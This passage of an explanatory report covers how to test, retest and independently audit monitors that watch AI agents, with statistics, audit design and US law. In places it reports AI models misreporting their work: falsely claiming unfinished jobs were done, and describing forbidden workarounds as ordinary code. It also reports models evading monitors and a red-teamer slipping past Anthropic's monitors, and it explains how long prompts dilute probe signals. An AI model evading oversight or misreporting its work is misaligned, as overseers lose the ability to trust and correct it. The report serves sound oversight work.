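| New kinds of task | False positive rate, and sensitivity on the new tasks | Unfamiliar false alarms, but no sign of the misses |
| Longer sessions | Either rate, depending on how the monitor combines its scores | A flood of alarms, or fewer than before |
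| Rarer target events | Precision | Fewer correct alarms |
| New monitor | Both rates | A longer or shorter queue |

Precision falls when the events become rarer, even if the monitor is as good as before. At a false positive rate of 0.037%, the company gets about 370 false alarms a month and 90 correct ones. If its agents improve and take 50 unauthorised actions a month instead of 100, the correct alarms fall to 45 and precision drops from 20% to 11%. The company would get the same numbers of false and correct alarms if the monitor's sensitivity had halved instead. It can use seeded cases to distinguish the two explanations, because it knows how many it put in.

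### Measuring whether a model can be monitored

A monitor's sensitivity depends partly on the model it watches. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behaviour. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor a model that reasons in French, even if the reasoning is complete and honest. They scored monitorability with g-mean² on three kinds of evaluation.

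In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor detects its influence on the answer. Suppose a model picks option D in 25% of attempts at a multiple-choice question, and in 85% when the prompt adds that a professor recommends D. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, so the monitor should report an influence in at least 71% of the D answers given with the hint (60 ÷ 85). Testers can't identify which ones, because the model sometimes picks D without the hint. A monitor that reports an influence in 71% of them therefore gets the maximum score for sensitivity, which is lenient because the true share could be higher. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and picked D at its usual 25% rate otherwise, the hint produced 80 of the 85 points, or 94%.

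Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few valid ways. For example, experts listed three ways to calculate a particle's speed, and if the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find evidence that it used one of them. These evaluations measure only sensitivity, because a model that gets the wrong answer may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

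In an outcome-property evaluation, testers build a situation in which the result shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated. Monitors caught most misbehaviour in these evaluations, except when the model's tools failed and it could falsely claim to have finished the job. This lie takes no planning, so the model may write nothing about it beforehand.

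Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned more. Guan and colleagues also followed two models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Monitorability rose early in training and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip for Codex Max, and these changes largely followed changes in the amount of reasoning. A company that lowers its agents' reasoning setting to save money may therefore make its monitor less sensitive without changing the monitor or the model. It could instead run a smaller model at a higher setting. Guan and colleagues found that this could match the larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation in total.

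Monitors given the reasoning kept their large advantage over action-only monitors at every reasoning setting. How much this advantage matters depends on the target event. The invented company's monitor can detect a deletion from the agent's commands alone. But if an agent performs badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to.

A retest also needs to be broad. When Guan and colleagues trained a model not to mention three topics in its reasoning, monitorability fell in only one of their 13 evaluations. A company that repeated only two or three of its old tests after an update could easily miss such a change.

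### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's more detailed *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from an updated version of Guan's evaluations.

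| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline happened because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and more often wrote almost none. Sometimes the wording also contributed. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol said more explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording on these tasks is necessarily deliberate concealment. In a medical evaluation, a patient's own diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on what looked like independent medical grounds.

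Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that Astra could solve half of the maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes in this way, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute warned that this estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI used Sol to monitor both models, which weakens the comparison because Sol may be better at reading its own style of reasoning. Guan and colleagues had raised the same concern about using OpenAI models to monitor other OpenAI models. Any such advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since an empty chain of thought gives no information to any monitor.

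OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It stressed that its concerns are based largely on tests of this kind, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

So a company can't assume that a sensitivity measured on Sol holds for Astra. It may rise or fall, depending on what the monitor reads. A company whose monitor relies on reasoning should expect more misses until tests show otherwise. A monitor that reads only commands might do better on Astra, but some of the improvement in OpenAI's tests came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol or from Astra hiding a forbidden task more clumsily.

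The decline also affects how to read flag counts. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90, while Astra received 45 flags. If the monitor still catches 90%, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 60%, Astra misbehaved 75 times. Astra behaved better in other OpenAI tests, so some of the drop probably reflects better behaviour, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

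A monitor is also harder to test on a better-behaved model, because the model produces fewer bad cases. OpenAI left out any outcome-property result based on fewer than three such cases. Even catching three out of three would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the catch rate. A company that moves to a better-behaved model will therefore depend more on seeded cases.

### Probes after a model update

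A probe depends on the monitored model more directly than a text monitor does. A simple probe measures how far the model's activations point in one direction. If further training rotates the relevant signal by 60 degrees, the probe picks up only half of it, even though the activations still contain the information.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes on models that had changed after the probes were trained. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, left most probles largely intact. Fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model often made them stale, though some degraded far more than others. The signal was usually still in the model, but the probe no longer lined up with it. Because a stale probe still produces scores as usual, an operator can't detect the problem without retesting.

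The study recommends retesting probes by default whenever the model's weights are adapted. It found that features known before deployment could predict which probes would go stale, so an operator with dozens of probes can start with those most at risk. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired a probe with little effort and no labelled cases. The operator then has to test the realigned probes and retrain only those that are still stale.

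### When the inputs change

Google's work on Gemini shows how much a monitor's performance can change when only the length of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train most of their probes and to set the thresholds. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, which they made by adding computer code to ordinary questions and to requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

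| How the monitor reaches its score | Attacks missed, short → long | False alarms on coding traffic, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all tokens | 13.7% → 99.1% | 1.1% → 0.5% |
| Averages with learned weights | 10.0% → 87.9% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Adds up the highest token scores | 9.5% → 0.0% | 1.1% → 82.1% |
| Takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% → 3.0% | 0.7% → 1.2% |
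| Asks a small language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) | 11.4% → 55.4% | 0.7% → 0.2% |

Averaging token scores across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. A 500-token request makes up half of a 1,000-token prompt but less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token one. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long harmless prompt is then much more likely than a short one to contain something that scores high.

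Within hours, an operator would switch off the probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The averaging probe's failure would be harder to notice. It missed almost every attack in long prompts, but its false alarms fell by half, so its operator might think it had improved.

Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the fourth row for further work. It handled long prompts well but missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 9% of short ones, even though its training had included such conversations. A monitor that works after one change in traffic may therefore fail after another.

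Retraining can help, but it may be expensive. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data for a probe with learned weights, the probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The long prompts were artificial, so a company should still test on its own long sessions.

Longer sessions also produce more false alarms from monitors that judge each step separately. With 50 steps per session, the invented company could stay within its review budget at a false positive rate of 0.0008% per step. If sessions grow to 100 steps and false alarms are independent, the same monitor would raise about 800 false alarms a month, but the company's reviewers can read only 500 alarms in total.

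The number of attempts matters too. Gao repeated the planted-instruction test using only one of the agent's ten attempts at each task, and reset the threshold each time. The text-based monitor's sensitivity at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt Gao used. The number of cases was small, but a range this wide suggests that results from repeated attempts may not apply to agents that get only one.

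Some monitors can become outdated while they are running. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for industrial maintenance that compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with earlier estimates it accepted. If the estimate has genuinely shifted, the monitor may reject it, keep the old ones for comparison and then reject the next estimate as well. When its thresholds were set for a 5% false alarm rate as if each reading were independent, it flagged 14% of normal readings in one dataset. Calibrating on whole machine histories reduced the rate to 2.7% across the full test set. But that method controls false alarms only on average, and only if new machines behave like those in the calibration set. The rate for a single machine could still be far above 5%.

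### Replacing the monitor

When a vendor offers a new version of the monitor, the company can run both versions on the same stored sessions. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 seeded cases and the new one catches 184, including 14 that the old one missed. The new version also misses 10 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen more than half the time, so this isn't evidence of an improvement. The company should also read the 10 new misses, because they may all involve the same kind of leak.

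The old threshold may not suit the new monitor, even if both give scores from 0 to 1. The company can run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks, then use the harmless sessions recorded in that time to choose a threshold.

Stored sessions are useful for testing a new monitor but not for testing the effect of a new agent model, because they contain the old model's reasoning and actions. After a model update, testers have to run the new model on the seeded tasks and label what it does.

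### Twenty seeded cases a week

A company can't repeat the full test every week, but it can run a small check. Suppose it passes 20 new seeded cases through the monitor each week and investigates if the monitor catches 15 or fewer. If the monitor's true sensitivity is 90%, this gives a false alert in about 4% of weeks, or roughly two a year. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the check triggers in about 76% of weeks and has a 94% chance of triggering at least once in two weeks.

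The check is much worse at detecting a smaller decline. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it triggers in only 37% of weeks, although using more cases makes detection more likely.

| Cases in the check | Investigate if the monitor catches | Alert at 90% sensitivity | Alert at 80% | Alert at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer | 4% | 56% | 94% |
| 80 | 67 or fewer | 5% | 84% | over 99% |

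The company could get 80 cases by pooling four weeks of 20. Four separate weekly checks would also have an 84% chance of catching a fall to 80%, but they would give at least one false alert in 16% of four-week periods, against 5% for the pooled check. Pooling is slower to catch a sudden failure, because three good weeks can offset a bad one. One week after a fall to 70%, a running four-week total would trigger an alert about 42% of the time, and the weekly check 76%. Using both makes sense, with the weekly check for breakdowns and the total for gradual decline, though this will produce slightly more false alerts.

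If the monitor deteriorates once a year, about two of every three alerts from the check will be false. The easiest response to an alert is to run another 20 cases immediately. A monitor that is still at 90% will fail this second batch only about 4% of the time, so a second failure is good reason to stop relying on the old test result.

These percentages assume that the cases are independent and equally hard from week to week. If testers write unusually subtle cases one week, the count will fall even if the monitor hasn't changed. Replaying a small fixed set of stored sessions every week also helps. If the monitor normally gives consistent verdicts, even one changed verdict may reveal an unannounced update.

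Seeded cases take review time if they reach the reviewers. Twenty a week would add about 78 alarms a month at 90% sensitivity. The company already expects about 460 a month, so the total would exceed the 500 its reviewers can handle. The company could stop most seeded alarms just before the review queue and let a few through to check the later stages.

The weekly check doesn't measure false alarms, but ordinary traffic produces enough of them to track. If they are independent of each other, a monitor that averages 370 false alarms a month will usually raise between about 330 and 410. A month with 550 would be a reason to investigate, even if the monitor had caught all the seeded cases.

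### When to repeat the full test

For a full retest, the company sets the threshold again and measures both error rates, using seeded sessions from the current model and harmless sessions from current traffic. It should do this when:

- it replaces or fine-tunes the model behind its agents
- it changes how much the agents reason, or how much of that reasoning the monitor can read
- the vendor changes the monitor's instructions or the model it runs on
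- agents get new tools or permissions, or a new group of users starts giving them different work
- sessions become much longer than those in the last test
- the company changes its definition of an unauthorised action
- the monitor misses a real incident that it should have caught, or fails two seeded batches in a row.

Smaller changes need less work. If unauthorised actions become rarer but otherwise stay the same, the company only has to recalculate precision and the reviewers' workload. After quantization, it can first rerun the seeded tasks on the compressed model, then do a full retest if the results have shifted.

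## How an auditor plans, runs and reports the test

The invented company can run all of these tests itself, but then its customers have to trust it about the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should use non-public information to check leading AI developers' safety claims. An auditor of a monitoring system should find out whether the system meets a stated requirement and publish a verdict that outsiders can rely on.

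### Design and operation

Suppose a firm requires two managers to approve every large payment. A financial auditor checks the rule's design, meaning whether it would prevent fraud if everyone followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people followed it all year. A monitoring system needs both checks, and they require different evidence.

| Stage | Evidence about design | Evidence about operation |
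|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Settings that determine which sessions go to the monitor | Sessions in the billing records, matched with the monitor's verdicts |
| Detection | The monitor's instructions, its threshold and how the company chose it | Results on seeded events and ordinary traffic |
| Filters | The rules for discarding alarms | Which correct alarms the filters kept |
| Review | Written procedures, staff rotas and the authority to stop an agent | When reviewers opened seeded alarms and what they did |

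It makes sense for the auditor to check the design first, because that can settle the matter without a test. For example, if reviewers look at alarms once a week, most events can't reach a reviewer within 24 hours.

Running a seeded test and reading the settings can each find faults that the other would miss. Suppose a forgotten setting switches off monitoring in one session in 1,000. A test with 60 seeded events has only about a 6% chance of including such a session, but an engineer who reads the settings may spot the fault. If the weekend reviewer left the company in March, the settings won't show it, but an event seeded on a weekend could reveal the gap.

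Company documents mostly show how monitoring is designed to work. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the lowest, auditors take most of a company's statements at face value. They can find glaring gaps between a policy and its paperwork, but can't tell whether staff do what the paperwork describes. At the second level, auditors spend months on the audit, repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff about how they actually make decisions.

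### Agreeing the requirement before the test

The invented company found that only 61 of 100 unauthorised actions reached its reviewers. It has since extended the monitor to more sessions and relaxed its filter. It now hires an auditor to test whether it meets a new requirement that at least 80% of seeded events reach a reviewer within 24 hours.

Before anyone sees a result, the auditor and the company have to agree in writing what it means for an alarm to reach a reviewer within 24 hours. "Reach" should mean that a person has opened the alarm, because otherwise an alarm that waits in the queue for a week would count as a success. The 24 hours start when the agent acts. An event counts as a failure if it raises no alarm or if the records don't show when a reviewer opened the alarm.

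They also agree that the 80% applies to the lower end of the confidence interval rather than to the measured rate, because the company considers a miss serious. The limit on false alarms stays at 0.037% of harmless sessions.

There is some disagreement about who should choose the requirement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set criteria themselves, not just check the ones a company prefers. This guards against a company setting its target at 50% and then advertising that it passed. But the company knows more than the auditor about its agents and how quickly staff can undo damage they cause. A reasonable compromise is for the company to propose the requirement and the auditor to report whether it is strict enough for the intended use.

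The contract should also protect the auditor's independence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large AI developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

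### What each form of access can show

An auditor can answer only the questions that the available evidence covers.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether the arithmetic and the claims agree | How the company chose its cases and what it left out |
| A query interface | Error rates on the auditor's own cases | Coverage, filters, reviewers and delays |
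| Logs | Coverage, delays and alarms in real use | Activity that nobody logged, and misses that nobody found |
| Work inside the company | The whole path, including settings and staff | Areas outside the sample and skilful deception |

Published figures are the weakest basis for a verdict, and GovAI found those from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

A query interface lets the auditor submit new cases and count the alarms. METR (2026) had this kind of access to the model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, and see the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published. An auditor could test a monitor through the same kind of interface, but would have to confirm that it runs the version the company uses.

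Logs show what happened in real use, but the company decides what to record and may decide which logs to hand over. The auditor should therefore choose the dates and sessions. If the company chooses a quiet month, even complete and accurate logs will understate the delays.

Working inside the company gives the auditor the best chance of finding faults in the design. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Measuring how often the monitors flagged prepared transcripts would not have revealed this weakness.

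Deeper access costs more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. Even the second level assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. They think ruling out deliberate deception would take continuous checks of hardware and records, and that such checks aren't yet feasible.

### Two reviews of AI companies

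Two larger exercises involving METR show how the terms of access affect what the public learns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents.

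| | Frontier Risk Report | Pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What reviewers could see | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about their use and monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What the company received | A private report for each company | A 61-page report |
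| What the public received | An industry report that companies had no right to approve | A broad summary |
| Who could redact | Each company, for its own private information | OpenAI, for sensitive information |
| Could reviewers disclose redactions? | Yes, and METR did so if it thought them highly relevant | Not independently |

The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. This is a judgement about risk rather than an error rate. METR could publish it without the companies' permission, but sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. An auditor should also let a company correct mistakes in a draft, but not change the verdict.

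A weaker term let any company leave the exercise without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Suppose ten companies start an audit on those terms and the three with the worst monitoring withdraw. Readers would see seven fairly good results and might think the whole industry's monitoring was that good. An auditor can prevent this by announcing at the start which companies are taking part.

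METR is unusually open about these limits. It says the exercise wasn't designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the terms and some of its later decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims it couldn't defend seems right, but readers can't check how many of the omitted claims fit that description.

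In the OpenAI pilot, the reviewers had deep access to the monitoring system but published much less than they saw. According to The Straits Times, they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them. They found several flaws that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR hasn't evaluated this claim. An audit contract should include payment for a second visit, because when a company repairs its monitor, its customers want to know whether the repair works.

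UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, says that the pilot was meant to test deep access and that the reviewers never intended it to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. It would therefore be unfair to judge it as a failed public audit. The reviewers expect later evaluations to be more open. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have.

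### What can stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an audit private, besides the risk of revealing where agents go unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Session logs can also contain customers' data.

But people outside the company can suffer when its monitoring fails. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI monitored the agents that attacked it. Outsiders can't protect themselves against a weakness they don't know about, and a company that controls all the evidence has an incentive to publish only the flattering parts.

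The auditor can usually publish the evidence for the verdict, because it consists of a few numbers that are rarely trade secrets. For example, reporting that 51 of 60 events reached a reviewer in time reveals nothing about how the monitor works. A reader needs the requirement, the counts, the confidence bound, the test conditions and the verdict. The auditor can leave the code, the text of the seeded events and the results for each platform out of the public version. Keeping the events secret also protects the next test.

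Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a minimum standard for what companies must report, either directly to government or in their public safety reports. A regulator that receives reports directly can see details that would be risky to publish, but customers still have to trust the regulator.

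A company can let only a few members of the audit team read particularly sensitive material, and only on site. It shouldn't be able to hide that it has removed something from the report. The auditor should be free to state what kind of information is missing, why, and whether the omission affects the verdict. If a company won't agree to this, the auditor should consider declining the job, because readers couldn't tell a complete report from one with its worst finding removed.

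### Choosing the events and hiding them from reviewers

The auditor should write the seeded events, because a company that has seen them can adjust its monitor to catch them, even without meaning to cheat. The company supplies accounts and dummy data but doesn't learn what the agents will do with them. The accounts and data should look ordinary, because reviewers will soon recognise the test if every account is called "audit".

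Interviews are most useful at this stage. The auditor asks developers which jobs the monitor interrupts and what they do when they are in a hurry. Suppose several admit they run urgent jobs through an old account because the monitor never blocks anything there. The auditor checks the billing records, finds that about 3% of agent sessions use that account, and so runs two of the 60 events through it. The account should get a larger share of the events if there is reason to think unauthorised actions are more common there.

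The auditor estimates how much the monitor catches from the 60 events alone, and doesn't use the developers' opinion because they rarely see what the monitor misses.

The auditor spreads the 60 events evenly over two months, including nights and weekends, so they add at most 30 alarms a month. The company expects about 460 other alarms a month, and its reviewers can handle 500. Running all 60 events in one month could overload the queue and cause some of the delays that the test is supposed to measure.

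Reviewers may know that a test is under way, but not which alarms belong to it. They may still notice the increase, because the test adds nearly 30 correct alarms to the usual 90 or so a month. About a quarter of the incidents in their queue are then tests.

After the test, the auditor can check whether reviewers could recognise the seeded alarms by showing each reviewer 20 correct alarms and asking which ones were seeded. A reviewer guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50. If several reviewers do that well, they probably recognised the tests and may have opened those alarms faster than usual, so the auditor should treat the test result as the best the system can do.

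During the two months, the company must not change the monitor, its threshold or the filter. The auditor records the settings at the start and compares them at the end. If the company has to make an urgent repair, the auditor reports events from before the repair separately from those after it.

Finally, the auditor checks each event against the records instead of relying on the company's dashboard. An event counts as a success only if the alarm identifies the seeded action and the log records that a person opened the alarm in time. For each failure, the auditor finds the stage where the monitoring process failed. At the invented company, 51 of the 60 events meet the requirement.

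| Stage | Events left | Events lost here |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the session | 58 | 2, both in the old account |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 54 | 4 |
| The filter keeps the alarm | 53 | 1 |
| A reviewer opens it within 24 hours | 51 | 2, both on a Saturday |

### From 51 out of 60 to a verdict

The measured rate of 85% is above the required 80%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 75%. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% would still get 51 or more of the 60 events to a reviewer about one time in five. The auditor therefore can't conclude with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

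The result also does not show that the system falls short, because it fits well with a true rate of 85% or even 90%. The correct verdict is "not shown", one of four an auditor can give.

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it | Result with 60 events |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The lower bound is at least 80% | 54 or more |
| Fit under stated conditions | The system meets the requirement for a part of the use that the auditor defined before the test | Depends on the part |
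| Not shown | The evidence doesn't settle the question | 43 to 53 |
| Unfit | The upper bound is below 80%, or the design can't meet the requirement | 42 or fewer |

The same total of 51 could have led to a different verdict if the auditor had planned from the start to report two platforms separately. Suppose the system had caught 40 of 40 events on one and 11 of 20 on the other. The lower bound for the first platform would be 93%. On the second, a system with a true rate of 80% would catch 11 or fewer only about one time in 100. The auditor could call the system fit for the first platform and unfit for the second.

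"Not shown" is also the right verdict if the company refuses to hand over its logs, or if the seeded events turn out to be far easier to detect than real ones. Adding more events wouldn't fix either problem.

The auditor should keep to the lower bound even if the company objects that its measured rate of 85% is above 80%. The company agreed to that rule, and switching to the measured rate now would mean choosing the rule to suit the result. The company could more reasonably complain that the test was too small. A system with a true rate of 85% has only an 18% chance of getting the 54 or more out of 60 it needs to pass, so the auditor should have warned at the planning stage that a good system would probably fail. With about 400 events, the same system would pass roughly four times in five. A result of 340 out of 400 is also 85%, but its lower bound is about 82%.

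The company can order this larger test, using new events and setting their number in advance. It shouldn't keep adding events until the total passes. It may prefer to make repairs first by monitoring the old account and finding someone to work on Saturdays. The unmonitored account and the lack of Saturday staff caused four of the nine failures.

The company should stop relying on the system for this purpose if the auditor finds it unfit. If the verdict is "not shown", the company can reasonably keep the monitor running in the meantime while it limits what agents may delete or send without approval, but it can't tell customers that the system has met the requirement.

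### A one-page report

A customer should be able to read the result and its limits on one page. The left-hand column can be a template for any monitoring tool, and the right-hand column gives the invented company's entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The company's agent monitor, filter and review team; version and settings unchanged during the test |
| Stated use | Finding agents that change, delete or send data without permission, or try to |
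| Requirement | At least 80% of seeded events reach a reviewer within 24 hours, judged by the one-sided 95% lower bound |
| False alarm limit | 0.037% of harmless sessions, judged by the one-sided 95% upper bound |
| Access | Settings, logs, billing records, test accounts and staff interviews |
| Events | 60, written by the auditor, unseen by the company and spread over two months |
| Blinding | Reviewers knew about the test but not which alarms belonged to it; they could not pick out the seeded ones afterwards |
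| Main result | 51 of 60 (85%); lower bound 75% |
| False alarms | 25 in 100,000 harmless sessions (0.025%); upper bound 0.035% |
| Where events were lost | Not examined 2, no alarm 4, filtered out 1, opened late 2 |
| Faults found | An unmonitored account that developers use for urgent jobs; no review on Saturdays |
| **Verdict** | **Not shown** |
| Not tested | Whether reviewers recognise the events and stop them in time |
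| Redactions | Platform names, at the company's request; no effect on the verdict |
| Expiry | When the agents' model, the monitor or the traffic changes enough to require a retest |
| Independence | Who paid, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature |

The entry on what the auditor didn't test is easy to leave out, but without it a customer might assume that the company stops every event that reaches a reviewer.

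### What the law requires

In December 2026, American rules and agreements say more about who should check a company's monitoring than about how well it has to work.

From 2028, Illinois's AI safety act, SB 315, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must examine both compliance with the act and the internal controls meant to ensure it, and describes the audit requirement as unique among the Illinois, California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a possible move from laws that require disclosure to laws that also require outside verification.

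The auditor must be able to see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read material on site and take no copies. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

Under the act, each developer has to publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages serious risks, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The act's audit provisions don't set a minimum sensitivity, a maximum false alarm rate or a time limit for reviewing alarms. An auditor can test a specific commitment in the framework, such as that 80% of seeded events will reach a reviewer within a day. But if a developer commits only to "appropriate monitoring", it might still comply even if its monitor misses half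 of all events. The law may therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to let an outside auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

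This commitment covers operation as well as design, but each company decides what its monitors are intended to do. A monitor meant to catch half of all unauthorised actions would be operating as intended if it caught half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies will meet to develop standards. Until they or a legislature agree on the share of unauthorised actions a monitor must catch, each buyer has to set that figure in its contract.
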